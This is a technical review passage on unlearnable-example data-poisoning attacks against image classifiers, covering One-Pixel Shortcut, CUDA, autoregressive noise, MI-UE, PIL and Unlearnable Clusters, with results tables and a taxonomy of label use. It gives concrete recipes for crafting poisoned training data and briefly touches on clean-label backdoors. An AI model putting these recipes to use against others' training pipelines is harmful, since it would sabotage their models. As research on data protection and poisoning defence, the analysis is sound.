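The search takes about 30 seconds for CIFAR-10, and the resulting one-pixel change cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.01% to 15.56%. The accuracy of two small vision transformers, which do not rely mainly on convolution, fell to about 18%. Changing three pixels instead of one lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.74%. These results are not directly comparable with those for 8/255 noise, because the one pixel can change from black to white, which exceeds the usual budget.

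*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) blurs images instead of adding noise to them. The attacker gives each class a small square filter, with one randomly chosen entry set to 1 and the others set to random numbers between 0 and a limit that controls the strength of the blur. Convolving an image with the filter replaces each pixel with a weighted mixture of its neighbours. The attacker then divides the image by its largest value to keep all pixels in range. Because the filter depends on the label, the victim learns to recognise the kind of blur. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (Kim and Sandoval-Segura, 2024) found that sharpening the images and filtering their frequencies makes them more useful for training, as one would expect if the blur is the shortcut.

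CUDA's effectiveness depends on making large changes to the images. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* includes a version of CUDA limited to changes of 8/255, and a ResNet-18 trained on it still reached 87.45% accuracy, compared with 91.45% when trained on clean images.

The remaining attack uses noise in which each value follows from its neighbours by a fixed rule. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, fill the first two rows and columns of an empty grid with random numbers. A three-by-three window then slides across the grid from the top left. At each stop it covers eight known values $x_{t-8},\dots,x_{t-1}$ and one empty cell, whose value is

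$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8x_{t-8}.$$

When the grid is full, the attacker discards the random rows and columns, scales the rest and adds it to one colour channel of the image. The label determines the coefficients $\beta$, with one set per colour channel for each class. The attacker draws them at random, scales them to sum to one, and rejects any set too similar to an earlier one. Every image starts from new random numbers, so no two images share a pattern, and averaging the images of a class does not reveal one.

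Convolutional networks can detect the noise easily, although it looks complicated. A filter that holds the eight coefficients, with $-1$ in the ninth place, returns exactly zero everywhere on noise from its own process. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used such filters to set the weights of a three-layer network by hand, and it classified the noise perfectly. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.62% to 11.75%. The same ten groups of coefficients also worked on two other ten-class datasets, where accuracy was 11.65% on STL-10 and 6.77% on SVHN's house numbers.

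### Is linear separability the reason?

Yu and colleagues went further than the general shortcut explanation and concluded that linear separability makes the attacks work and is sufficient for their success.

Autoregressive noise shows that an attack can work without linearly separable noise. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear model to the noise alone and reached only 39.58% accuracy, compared with 53.88% for the same model on clean images. This noise is easy for a convolutional network to learn but not for a linear model.

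Linear separability isn't sufficient either. When Yu and colleagues gave each pixel its own number instead of enlarging the noise into blocks, the classes were still easy to separate linearly, but victim models trained on this noise kept high test accuracy. These models were trained with the standard practice of randomly shifting and flipping images. A shift of a few pixels leaves an eight-pixel block mostly overlapping its old position but scrambles a pattern that changes from pixel to pixel. How easily noise is learned therefore depends on the victim's architecture and training as well as on the noise.

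Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*. A linear classifier loses little accuracy when trained on error-minimising noise, although it should be the model most vulnerable to a linear shortcut. Its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 39.13% after clean training and 32.09% after training on the noise, while ResNet-18 fell from 94.45% to 24.17%. The two-number example suggests that a linear classifier can put a large weight on the noise and still keep a positive weight on the content, which helps again when the noise is gone. The result counts against linear separability as a complete explanation, but not against shortcuts in general.

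In the 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested whether the noise really replaces the image content. They froze the layers of a ResNet-18 trained on perturbed images and fitted a new final layer using 5,000 clean images. They repeated this with the network from each pass through the training data and recorded the best test accuracy. An untrained network with random parameters scores 35.97% in this test.

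| Noise used in training | Best accuracy with a new final layer (%) |
|---|---|
| None (random parameters) | 35.97 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 34.09 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 39.56 |
| Synthetic patches | 43.31 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 47.70 |
| NTGA | 57.12 |
| Autoregressive | 58.73 |
| Random, class-wise | 66.79 |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 69.99 |

Error-minimising noise comes closest to replacing the image content completely. With error-maximising noise and NTGA, the network's features become more useful as training goes on. Error-maximising noise contains features of other classes, which the new final layer can use. With autoregressive noise and class-wise random noise, the network learns something about the content in the first few passes, then loses it as it comes to rely on the noise. A shortcut can therefore replace the content even if the network does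 not learn the shortcut first.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that such images may not protect privacy, because a network can extract useful features from them. The 69.99% result is less alarming for owners than it sounds, because anyone with 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images can train on those instead. In the 2022 paper, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on a clean tenth of the dataset reached 81.01%. The test shows that the network retains information about the images' content, but it doesn't show that the perturbed images are worth having.

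### Mutual information and MI-UE

Zhu and colleagues propose a different measure to explain why the attacks work. A victim trained on perturbed images produces a representation $Z$ of a clean image and a representation $Z'$ of its perturbed version. The mutual information $I(Z,Z')$ measures how much information one representation provides about the other. If the noise determines $Z'$, the two have little in common, and what the victim learned from perturbed images will not carry over to clean ones.

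Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of entries. Zhu and colleagues therefore project the representations onto 2,000 random pairs of directions, estimate the mutual information between the two resulting numbers for each pair, and average the results. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.71 with clean training data, 0.67 with random noise, 0.64 with error-minimising noise and 0.59 with error-maximising noise. Three other estimators gave different values but a similar trend.

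Across ten kinds of noise, the rank correlation between the drop in mutual information and the drop in accuracy was 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The rank correlation between linear separability and the drop in accuracy was only 0.03 for the noise alone and 0.28 for the perturbed images. The 0.78 somewhat overstates the link with mutual information because the ten include ineffective random noise at one extreme and, at the other, Zhu and colleagues' own attack, which they designed to lower mutual information. Their figures for the other eight attacks give a correlation of 0.57. Autoregressive noise, for instance, lowers mutual information more than error-maximising noise does but hurts accuracy less.

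They also intervened on mutual information directly by adding a penalty for it to the error-minimising objective. The mutual information estimate fell from 0.64 to 0.53, and the victim's accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. With error-maximising noise, the same penalty lowered accuracy from 11.21% to 10.01%.

Their attack, Mutual Information Unlearnable Examples (MI-UE), takes an indirect route because mutual information is difficult to optimise. If the perturbed representations of each class roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution with covariance $\Sigma_y$, then

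$$I(Z,Z')\;\le\;\text{constant}+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[\log\det\Sigma_y\big]+H(Z'\mid Z)+\text{small error}.$$

The determinant of $\Sigma_y$ measures how widely the representations of class $y$ are spread. $H(Z'\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the perturbed representation when the clean one is known. Zhu and colleagues treat it as constant once the noise method and the training algorithm are fixed. Under this assumption, the attacker can lower the bound by making the network's representations of all images in a class similar. But the noise changes throughout the optimisation, and $H(Z'\mid Z)$ may change with it, so the inequality motivates the attack but doesn't prove that the attack reduces mutual information.

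Let $z_j$ be the surrogate's representation of perturbed image $j$ in a batch. The main part of the loss for that image is

$$\log\left(1+\frac{\sum_{k:\,y_k\ne y_j}\exp(z_j^{\top}z_k/\tau)}{\sum_{k:\,y_k=y_j}\exp(z_j^{\top}z_k/\tau)}\right),$$

with $\tau=0.1$. It is small when image $j$ resembles others with its own label and differs from those with other labels. A minor second term reduces the distances between representations. As in error-minimisation, the procedure alternates between training the surrogate and revising the noise, here with ten small gradient steps that lower the new loss. The labels enter at both stages, to train the surrogate and to decide which images should look alike.

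With the usual 8/255 budget, ResNet-18 scored 9.95% on CIFAR-10, 1.17% on CIFAR-100 and 1.03% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, all within 0.2 percentage points of chance. With half that budget, it scored 10.49% on CIFAR-10. The attack also works when an owner can perturb only one class. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 aeroplanes fell from 95.9% to 0.0%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at about 95%. On a single class of CIFAR-100, MI-UE reduced accuracy to 1%, while autoregressive noise had no effect, leaving it at 90%.

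Computing the noise took 3.6 hours for CIFAR-10 and 45 hours for the ImageNet subset on one Nvidia A800 GPU. Noise computed with a fifth of the usual number of rounds still reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 15.39%.

Zhu and colleagues present mutual information as an alternative to the shortcut explanation, but the two are compatible. Noise that makes all dogs look alike to a network, and different from all cats, encodes the label in a form the network can use. A linear model classified 99.89% of MI-UE's noise correctly. Mutual information adds a way to measure how far the victim's representation has moved away from the content, which depends on the victim as well as the noise. A linear victim's representation is just the pixels, which small noise can hardly change, and MI-UE lowered such a victim's accuracy only from 39.13% to 36.60%.

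### A linear surrogate in place of a deep one

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, also from 2026, describes an attack of the same name (PIL) that takes linear separability as its starting point. If victims learn noise that a linear model can read, a linear model should be enough to design it. The attacker trains a linear classifier $f$ on the clean images and their labels, then holds it fixed. For each image $x$ with label $y$, they look for a pattern $\delta$ within the 8/255 budget that minimises

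$$0.9\;\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\delta),y\big)+0.1\;\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x-\delta),\,\text{uniform}\big),$$

and release the image $x-\delta$. The cross-entropy term CE makes the classifier assign the pattern to the image's own class. The term KL, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, makes the classifier's prediction for the released image as close as possible to an even guess over all classes.

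The linear classifier has no constant term, so its score for $x-\delta$ is its score for $x$ minus its score for $\delta$. Subtracting the "dog" pattern from a dog picture therefore removes the evidence for "dog" that a linear model could detect. It also leaves a negative imprint of that pattern on every dog picture, and the victim learns that this imprint means "dog". The attack needs labels both to train the linear classifier and to choose the class that each pattern stands for.

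ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 92.11% to 12.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.00% to 2.26% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The deeper ResNet-50 still had 20.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the shuffling test, the ResNet-18 victim classified 96.60% of the training images by the noise rather than the image, nearly twice the share that Wu and colleagues found with error-minimising noise.

The paper also compares several attacks on CIFAR-10 by the accuracy of the victim, a ResNet-18, and the time needed to make the noise.

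| Attack | Surrogate | Test accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.45 | – |
| Synthetic patches | none | 23.92 | 2.5 |
| CUDA, held to 8/255 | none | 87.45 | 9 |
| PIL | linear | 12.87 | 41 |
| Error-minimising | deep network | 24.82 | 1,650 |
| Autoregressive | none | 17.57 | 15,230 |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | deep network | 19.11 | 40,140 |

PIL is about 40 times as fast as error-minimisation and does more damage. Autoregressive noise was slow to make even though it needs no surrogate. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe it as quick, but here it took more than four hours, possibly because the window has to compute the values one after another. The synthetic patches did less damage here than in Yu and colleagues' tests, where victims scored 13.54%, but the noise in this comparison was limited to about three-quarters of its original size.

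*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* also argues that unlearnable examples in general work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. The evidence comes from a one-step adversarial attack on the trained victim, since such an attack should work better on a more linear network. With half the training images perturbed by PIL, a step of 1/255 cut the victim's accuracy by 44.4 percentage points, compared with 28.0 points for a network trained on the clean half alone. All eight kinds of noise tested increased the loss of accuracy, by 9.6 to 25.4 points.

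This measure is indirect, because a network that relies on faint patterns will be sensitive to small changes whether or not it has become more linear. Autoregressive noise, which a linear model cannot separate, produced one of the largest increases, 25.2 points, so the test probably detects reliance on faint patterns in general. The accuracies also count against the argument. The linear classifiers that Zhu and colleagues trained on perturbed images scored between 32% and 37% on clean ones. A deep network that had merely become linear should do about as well, but ResNet-18 models trained on PIL-poisoned images score below 13%.

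## What it means for an attack to be label-free

All the availability attacks described so far use labels, but some use them much less than others. MI-UE consults them at every stage of its optimisation, whereas the synthetic patches of Yu and colleagues only require the attacker to know which images belong to the same class. Researchers describe such differences with words like "clean-label", "unsupervised", "label-free" and "label-agnostic", which answer four different questions:

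1. Does the attacker edit any labels?
2. Does the loss that shapes the noise contain labels?
3. Does the attacker read labels only to allocate patterns, that is, to decide which image gets which one?
4. Must the victim's labels match the attacker's?

### Editing, computing, allocating and matching

"Clean-label" describes only what an attacker edits, so an attacker who leaves the labels unchanged may still read them. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, separates attacks that flip labels from attacks that change only the images. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) classifies backdoor attackers by what they know as well as what they edit. The dirty-label attacker knows and edits both images and labels, the clean-label attacker knows the labels but edits only the images, and the no-label attacker has only the images. In work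 on availability attacks, "clean-label" usually covers any attacker who leaves the labels unchanged, whether or not they know them.

An attack is label-free if the loss used to compute its noise does not contain labels. Error-minimisation depends on labels, because relabelling an image of a dog as a cat changes the gradient and therefore the noise. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) uses a loss that only compares altered views of images, so an attacker can compute the noise for unlabelled images.

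An attack is label-free only if labels affect neither how the patterns are computed nor which pattern each image receives. Even when the loss does not use labels, the attacker may need them to allocate the patterns. He et al. also have a class-wise version of their attack, which sums the gradients over all images of a class and gives those images one shared pattern. Synthetic patches, CUDA and autoregressive noise do not use a loss, but relabelling a dog as a cat would still change the pattern it receives.

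Many label-free designs rely on a network that someone else trained on labelled or captioned images. They count as label-free because the attacker never reads the labels of the images being perturbed. DeepConfuse is a borderline case, since its generator needs labelled images during training but can then perturb unlabelled ones.

Whether the attacker's labels match the victim's depends on the victim, whom the attacker does not control. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) calls the usual assumption that both give an image the same label "label-consistency", and calls the setting without it "label-agnostic". For example, someone who scrapes a photograph that its owner labeled "cat" may label it "animal", and a ten-class dataset may be relabeled with five or twenty classes.

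*Unlearnable Clusters* tested error-minimising noise, error-maximising noise, DeepConfuse and synthetic patches on CIFAR-10. The attacker labelled the images with ImageNet classes guessed by a surrogate, while the victim used the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. None of the four kinds of noise stopped the victim from learning. The use of ImageNet is probably not in itself the reason they failed, because Huang and colleagues matched ImageNet patterns to the CIFAR-10 classes by hand, and those patterns worked well.

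### Gradient-free and model-free attacks

Some other terms describe the attacker's tools rather than the use of labels. A gradient-free attack computes no derivatives through a network, and a model-free or surrogate-free attack uses no network at all. Most gradient-free attacks are also model-free, but an attacker could use a pretrained network to sort images into groups and then add a random pattern to each group. That attack would be gradient-free and label-free but not model-free.

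In *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Fang, Li and colleagues class synthetic patches, autoregressive noise, CUDA and the One-Pixel Shortcut as model-free. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* classes the first three as surrogate-free. All four attacks need labels, whereas He and colleagues' sample-wise attack uses a surrogate and gradients but no labels.

Model-free attacks also differ in whether they need the images. Synthetic patches do not, but the One-Pixel Shortcut searches the images of each class for a pixel position that will stand out. Fang and colleagues' description of model-free noise as unrelated to the features of the clean data therefore fits synthetic patches but not the One-Pixel Shortcut.

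*Checkerboard* (2026) similarly divides clean-label backdoor attacks into learning-based attacks, which train a surrogate or optimise the trigger, and learning-free attacks, which add a fixed trigger. The paper's own trigger comes from a formula and requires no training data. But a clean-label backdoor attacker, as Wang and colleagues define one, still knows the labels.

### The information argument

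Let $X$ be a clean image, $Y$ the label that the victim will give it, and $N$ the noise. The mutual information

$$I(N;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid N)$$

measures how much the noise reduces uncertainty about the label. With ten equally common classes, $H(Y)=\log_2 10\approx3.32$ bits. A label-guided attacker who knows the victim's labels can put all 3.32 bits into the noise, whatever the images look like, by giving each class its own pattern.

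A label-free attacker computes $N=g(X,R)$, where $R$ stands for random numbers drawn without regard to the label. The noise can then depend on the label only through the image's content. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

$$I(N;Y)\le I(X;Y).$$

Processing an image can lose information about its label but cannot add any. The bound still holds if $g$ includes a network trained on other data.

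For ordinary photographs, this bound hardly restricts the attacker. The image nearly determines the label, so $I(X;Y)$ is close to 3.32 bits, and a good pretrained model can extract most of that. If the model guesses 95% of the labels correctly, its guesses carry at least

$$\log_2 10-h(0.95)-0.05\log_2 9\approx2.88\text{ bits},$$

where $h(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The attacker can give each guessed class its own pattern and lose little compared with using the true labels. DeepConfuse comes some way towards this. Feng and colleagues' victim could name the class of 72.98% of test images from the noise alone, so by the same formula that noise carried at least 1.6 bits about the label.

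The bound is strict only when the picture reveals little about the label. Suppose a lender labels portraits by whether the person later repaid a loan. Noise computed from a portrait cannot predict repayment any better than the portrait does. But a classifier trained on clean portraits would not learn much either, so an attack would have little to prevent.

The inequality also doesn't account for how easily a network can learn the information, which determines whether the noise works as a shortcut. A label-free attack has to turn some of the information already in the image into a pattern that the network learns sooner.

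### Two examples

Suppose an attacker has 50,000 images from ten equal classes but no labels. They sort the images into ten groups by similarity and give each group its own pattern. A different class is the most common in each group and makes up a share $p$ of its images, called the purity. The rest of the group comes evenly from the other nine classes.

A victim that uses only the pattern can classify a share $p$ of the training images correctly. The pattern carries $\log_2 10-h(p)-(1-p)\log_2 9$ bits about the label. The remaining uncertainty about the label, multiplied by $\ln 2$ to convert it from bits to nats, is the lowest average cross-entropy loss the victim can reach from the pattern alone.

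| Purity (%) | Information about the label (bits) | Lowest loss from the pattern alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.32 | 0 |
| 87 | 2.35 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 1.97 | 0.94 |
| 45 | 0.59 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.30 |

At 80% purity, the pattern points to the wrong class for 10,000 images. The loss cannot fall below 0.94 unless the victim also learns something else, such as the images' content or the individual exceptions. At 100% purity, the loss could fall to zero without the victim learning either. The victim may not learn much from the exceptions, though, because they are the images that the attacker's grouping confused with another class. These loss figures are therefore not enough to predict the victim's test accuracy.

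Real groupings vary about this much. In their work on backdoors, Wang and colleagues used K-means, an algorithm that gathers points around a chosen number of centres, to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten groups based on representations a network had learned without labels. They chose to poison the smallest group that was big enough for their purpose. Its purity was 86.93% in a good run, 45.48% in a bad one and occasionally only about 20%. The groups ranged from 2,000 to more than 10,000 images, and larger ones tended to be less pure, so the average purity across all ten was probably lower than that of the chosen group.

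Now suppose the attacker does have correct labels for a collection of photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. They add one pattern to all the cats and another to all the dogs. The victim, however, wants to tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones. If half the cats and half the dogs are indoors, the pattern carries no information about the victim's label. The victim has to learn what rooms and gardens look like, and the attack fails.

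If 80% of the cats are indoors and 80% of the dogs are outdoors, the pattern alone predicts the correct label for 80% of the training images. It therefore carries $1-h(0.8)\approx0.28$ bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1. In the ten-class example, 80% purity gave 1.97 bits out of 3.32, a much larger share. With only two classes, random guessing is already right half the time, so 80% is less of an improvement.

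A label-free attacker whose groups happened to separate cats from dogs would have the same problem. A label-free attack is therefore not always label-agnostic, and an attack that uses labels can be label-agnostic within limits. For example, if each CIFAR-10 class has its own pattern and the victim only distinguishes animals from vehicles, the pattern still determines the label. The attack is less effective against a victim who divides dogs into breeds, because all the dogs share one pattern.

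By this reasoning, the ImageNet-based noise in the *Unlearnable Clusters* tests should have had some effect, since most ImageNet classes are narrower than CIFAR-10 classes. Perhaps the surrogate classified such small images poorly, or the victim model could not easily learn so many patterns per class.

### Random noise with and without labels

Experiments with random noise show how much an attack can gain just from using labels to decide which images share the same noise. Huang and colleagues drew random noise within 8/255 either separately for each image or once for each class. Neither version uses a surrogate model, gradients or the content of the images. ResNet-18 still learned to classify CIFAR-10 when each image had its own noise, but when all images in a class shared noise, it learned little that was useful for clean images, especially after the fifteenth epoch. Sandoval-Segura and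 colleagues put the accuracy at about 90% with separate noise and about 10% with shared noise. The labels account for the whole difference, because they determine which images share noise.

Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the correlation between class-wise noise and the label. They also note that a victim can avoid much of the damage by stopping training at around the fifteenth pass.

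Drawing a separate pattern for each image is like the grouping example with 50,000 groups of one image. Every group is pure, but no pattern recurs, so the victim could use the patterns only by memorising each one. Huang and colleagues tested a milder version of this with error-minimising noise. They made two patterns for each class and added one of the two, chosen at random, to each image in that class. ResNet-18's accuracy was 25.41%, compared with 16.42% for a single pattern per class.

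Contrastive learning also resists separate random noise. He et al. found that the noise lowered linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 91.8% to 90.4% when the victim used SimCLR, a common contrastive method.

Knowing the labels doesn't guarantee a successful attack, though. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested class-wise random noise of about the same overall size on other networks. ResNet-18 reached only 18.45% accuracy, but VGG-19 reached 81.98% and EfficientNet 86.89%. With noise half that size, ResNet-18 reached 93.76%, as good as with clean data. The noise determined the label in every case. When they replaced the pixel-by-pixel noise with sixteen patches of uniform colour per class, at the full size, accuracy fell to 19.86% for VGG-19 and 16.94% for EfficientNet. Both kinds of noise carry the same 3.32 bits of information about the label, but these networks evidently learn the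 patches more easily.

Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, tested whether it matters which noise goes with which class. They exchanged CIFAR-10 noise between classes, apparently keeping each class's noise together, since a random scramble would have broken the link with the labels. Synthetic patches worked as well as before, with accuracy at 14.07% before the exchange and 13.15% after. With error-minimising noise, accuracy rose from 15.88% to 30.15%, and to 30.74% when they exchanged the noise only among images of the same class. This noise therefore depends partly on the image it was made for, as the shuffling test of Wu and colleagues had already suggested.

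With patches, an attacker without labels only needs groups of images that the victim is likely to label alike. They don't need to know what any class is called or which pattern suits it.

### Published classifications

Ren and colleagues divide unlearnable examples into supervised ones, made using labels, and unsupervised ones, made using contrastive learning. Their own attack falls between the two, combining a contrastive loss with a term that makes the noise similar within each class and different between classes. That term needs labels, so the attack is label-guided. The class-wise noise of He and colleagues would count as unsupervised because of its loss, although the attacker needs labels to assign it to images.

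The most detailed classification is a table that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026. It has separate columns for gradient-free and label-free attacks, and it distinguishes properties a method was designed to have from those it has only partly. The table lists synthetic patches, the One-Pixel Shortcut and CUDA as gradient-free but not label-free, which is consistent with their use of labels. The attacks marked label-free include *Unlearnable Clusters* and Deep Hiding, which hides one image inside another. The table does not include contrastive poisoning, the attack by He and colleagues.

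Autoregressive noise uses labels, although it too has at least a partial label-free mark. The procedure that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues published takes an image and its label as input and uses the label to select the coefficients, so ten classes with three colour channels need 30 sets. The information argument leads to the same conclusion. A network can identify the class perfectly from the noise, which does not depend on the image. If the noise did not depend on the label either, it could not predict the class at all.

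The label-free mark may reflect the parts of the procedure that need no labels. The random search for coefficients needs only the number of classes, and it took about 11 hours on one processor for ten classes. The attacker can then reuse the coefficients on any dataset with that many classes or fewer. But the same is true of the patterns for synthetic patches and the random filters of CUDA, which have no label-free mark.

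Zhang and colleagues say that feature collision, which moves an image's representation towards that of a chosen target, is not label-free because the attacker needs rough knowledge of the categories. Autoregressive noise requires the exact class of every image. Zhang and colleagues' table also lists this noise as class-wise, which is hard to reconcile with being label-free. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call it sample-wise because each image gets different noise, but all images of a class share the rule that generates the noise.

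The table below applies the four questions to the main methods. In the last column, "yes" means the noise failed with different labels in the *Unlearnable Clusters* tests, and "probably" means the design suggests it would fail. If the attacker uses no labels, the victim's labels have nothing to match, but the noise may still work better with some of the victim's possible labels than with others.

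| Method | Edits labels | Labels in the loss or search | Labels only allocate patterns | Victim's labels must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | yes | no | no | yes, the victim must keep the false labels |
| Random noise, one draw per image | no | no | no | nothing to match |
| Random noise, one draw per class | no | no | yes | probably |
| DeepConfuse, error-minimising and error-maximising noise | no | yes | no | yes |
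| NTGA, MI-UE, PIL | no | yes | no | probably |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | no | yes, in one term | no | probably |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | no | yes, it searches class by class | no | probably |
| Synthetic patches | no | no | yes | yes |
| CUDA, autoregressive noise | no | no | yes | probably |
| Contrastive poisoning, class-wise | no | no | almost, they also pool gradients | probably, for supervised victims |
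| Contrastive poisoning, sample-wise | no | no | no | nothing to match |
| Unlearnable Clusters | no | no | no | nothing to match |

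## Substitute labels: perturbing groups of similar images

An attacker who has no labels can use a pretrained network to group similar images, then give each group its own noise. *Unlearnable Clusters* does this. Its groups don't have to match the victim's classes in number or content, and the attacker doesn't try to guess those classes. Some other attacks do guess the classes, so they are more like label-guided attacks with some of the labels wrong.

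### How Unlearnable Clusters makes its noise

The attacker uses a pretrained network, by default a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, to compute a representation of every image. K-means then groups these representations into $p$ clusters. It starts with $p$ centres, assigns each representation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The default is $p=10$, regardless of how many classes the dataset has.

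All images in a cluster receive the same pattern. A generator network $\mathcal{G}$ produces this pattern from an array of random numbers $\sigma$. It never sees the images, so training it is just an indirect way of adjusting one pattern. For cluster $\mathcal{C}_i$, the attacker looks for the generator parameters

$$\theta_i=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{C}_i} d\big(f_s(x+\mathcal{G}(\sigma;\theta)),\,\mu_{g(i)}\big),$$

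where $f_s$ gives the surrogate's representation of an image, $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$, and $d$ measures distance. The rule $g$ picks a wrong centre for each cluster. It sends cluster $i$ to the centre of cluster $i+1$, and the last cluster to the centre of the first. The procedure clips the pattern to the budget and then starts again with a fresh generator for the next cluster.

Suppose cluster 3 holds mostly long-haired cats and cluster 4 mostly terriers. The attacker adjusts the third pattern until adding it to any picture in cluster 3 brings that picture's representation close to the average terrier's. The fourth pattern moves the terriers towards cluster 5.

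*Unlearnable Clusters* resembles the class-targeted noise of Fowl and colleagues, which pushed each class towards the one three places along the list. It differs by using clusters instead of labelled classes, a distance between representations instead of the cross-entropy loss, and one shared pattern for each cluster. *SoK*, a survey by Zhang and colleagues, lists the method as error-minimising. But it lists other methods that minimise a loss towards a wrong target as error-maximising, and by that rule *Unlearnable Clusters* is error-maximising too.

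The idea for the loss came from plots of what victim models had learned from error-minimising and error-maximising noise on CIFAR-10. The perturbed images of a class bunched together along some directions and moved away from the region where clean images lie. The new loss aims for both effects by pulling each cluster towards a single, wrong point. The conference slides for *Unlearnable Clusters* also link the shared pattern to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network when added to almost any image. Such a pattern can overwrite an image's own features, and a network also responds to the pattern alone.

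The clusters can only reflect distinctions the surrogate makes. A second version of the attack therefore replaces the ImageNet network with CLIP, a pair of networks for images and text. CLIP was trained on more than 400 million captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar vectors. The attack uses only the image network, both to find the clusters and to compute the loss. Captions cover far more subjects than 1,000 fixed classes, so the representations should depend less on any one set of categories.

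### Results on six datasets

The datasets were Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog), Cars, Flowers, Food, SUN397 (397 kinds of scene) and the first 100 classes of ImageNet. The victims trained from random parameters. For comparison, *Unlearnable Clusters* tested synthetic patches, DeepConfuse, error-minimising noise and two kinds of error-maximising noise, all made with labels the surrogate predicted. The table gives ResNet-18's test accuracy in per cent.

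| Dataset | Clean training data | Five label-guided attacks, guessed labels | Clusters, ImageNet surrogate | Clusters, CLIP surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 62.31 | 50.86–54.70 | 12.21 | 4.69 |
| Cars | 67.18 | 51.11–54.43 | 33.57 | 4.74 |
| Flowers | 67.18 | 50.58–52.74 | 35.55 | 10.07 |
| Food | 78.97 | 73.13–75.47 | 55.29 | 19.07 |
| SUN397 | 43.08 | 34.41–38.51 | 20.38 | 3.89 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 77.76 | 55.12–74.69 | 54.80 | 39.78 |

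With CLIP, accuracy on Pets was close to the 2.7% expected by chance. The CLIP version also beat all five label-guided attacks on every dataset with the other two victims, EfficientNet-B1 and RegNetX-1.6GF. Results with the ImageNet surrogate are less even than the huge and consistent margin the paper claims for both versions. On the ImageNet subset, DeepConfuse did almost as much damage to ResNet-18 (55.12%) and more to RegNetX, which scored 49.88% with DeepConfuse and 56.10% with the clusters. The clean figure for Flowers is also suspect, because it is identical to the one for Cars and the other two networks scored only about 52% on clean Flowers.

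It isn't clear why the attack is so much weaker on ImageNet. Each generator trained for 10 passes through that dataset instead of 50, which may have been too few. The use of only ten patterns for 100 classes was probably not the problem, since ten were enough for the 397 classes of SUN397. The amount of data may matter more. Pets has about 100 training images per class, Food has 750 and ImageNet up to 1,300, and the victim model's accuracy under the CLIP version of the attack rises in the same order. With more images of each class, a victim model is more likely to learn their content despite the noise.

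Increasing the number of clusters beyond ten made little difference on Pets, though values up to 40 tended to strengthen the attack slightly. Even five clusters did more damage than the label-guided attacks. If an owner perturbs only some classes, the victim learns almost nothing from those classes but learns the clean ones as usual.

### What a victim learns from ten patterns

After training on Pets perturbed with the ImageNet surrogate, ResNet-18 correctly classified 100% of the perturbed training images and more than 60% of perturbed test images. The test accuracy is about the same as that of a network trained and tested on clean images. *Unlearnable Clusters* takes this to mean that the noise has concealed the real data.

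The ten patterns alone cannot produce that score. A victim model that used only the pattern would give the same answer for every image in a cluster. It could predict at most ten of the 37 breeds, so if the breeds were equally common, it would be right on at most 27% of images. The victim must therefore have learned to tell breeds apart within a cluster, in a way that works only when the pattern is present. Perhaps it uses the pattern to narrow the choice to a few breeds, then uses the animal's appearance to choose among them. On a clean image, the first step would select the wrong breeds, so the second would rarely find the right one.

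This differs from class-wise noise made with true labels, where the pattern alone identifies the class. Ten patterns carry at most 3.32 bits of information, but identifying one of 37 equally common breeds takes 5.21, so at least 1.89 bits must come from the image itself. The attack evidently still works, so a pattern that supplies only part of the label can be enough to spoil the rest of what the victim learns.

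### The relabelling test

*Unlearnable Clusters* relabelled the perturbed Pets images to simulate a victim with different classes. BERT, a language model, turned the names of the 37 breeds into vectors, and K-means merged breeds with similar vectors into between 5 and 36 new classes. ResNet-18 trained on these labels scored close to chance for each number of classes, with either surrogate.

But each new class is a union of old ones, so a pattern that determines the breed also determines the merged class. Class-wise noise made from the original 37 labels should pass this test too. The test shows that the noise doesn't depend on one level of detail in the labels. A harder test would use labels that split each breed, such as puppies and kittens against adult animals.

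The comparison with label-guided attacks has a different problem. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's labels might well use an ImageNet network's guesses, so the set-up is reasonable, but those guesses can divide a small dataset among as many as 1,000 classes, whereas the clusters divide it among ten. Huang and colleagues found that even two patterns per class weakened class-wise noise, so some of the clusters' advantage may come from using fewer patterns.

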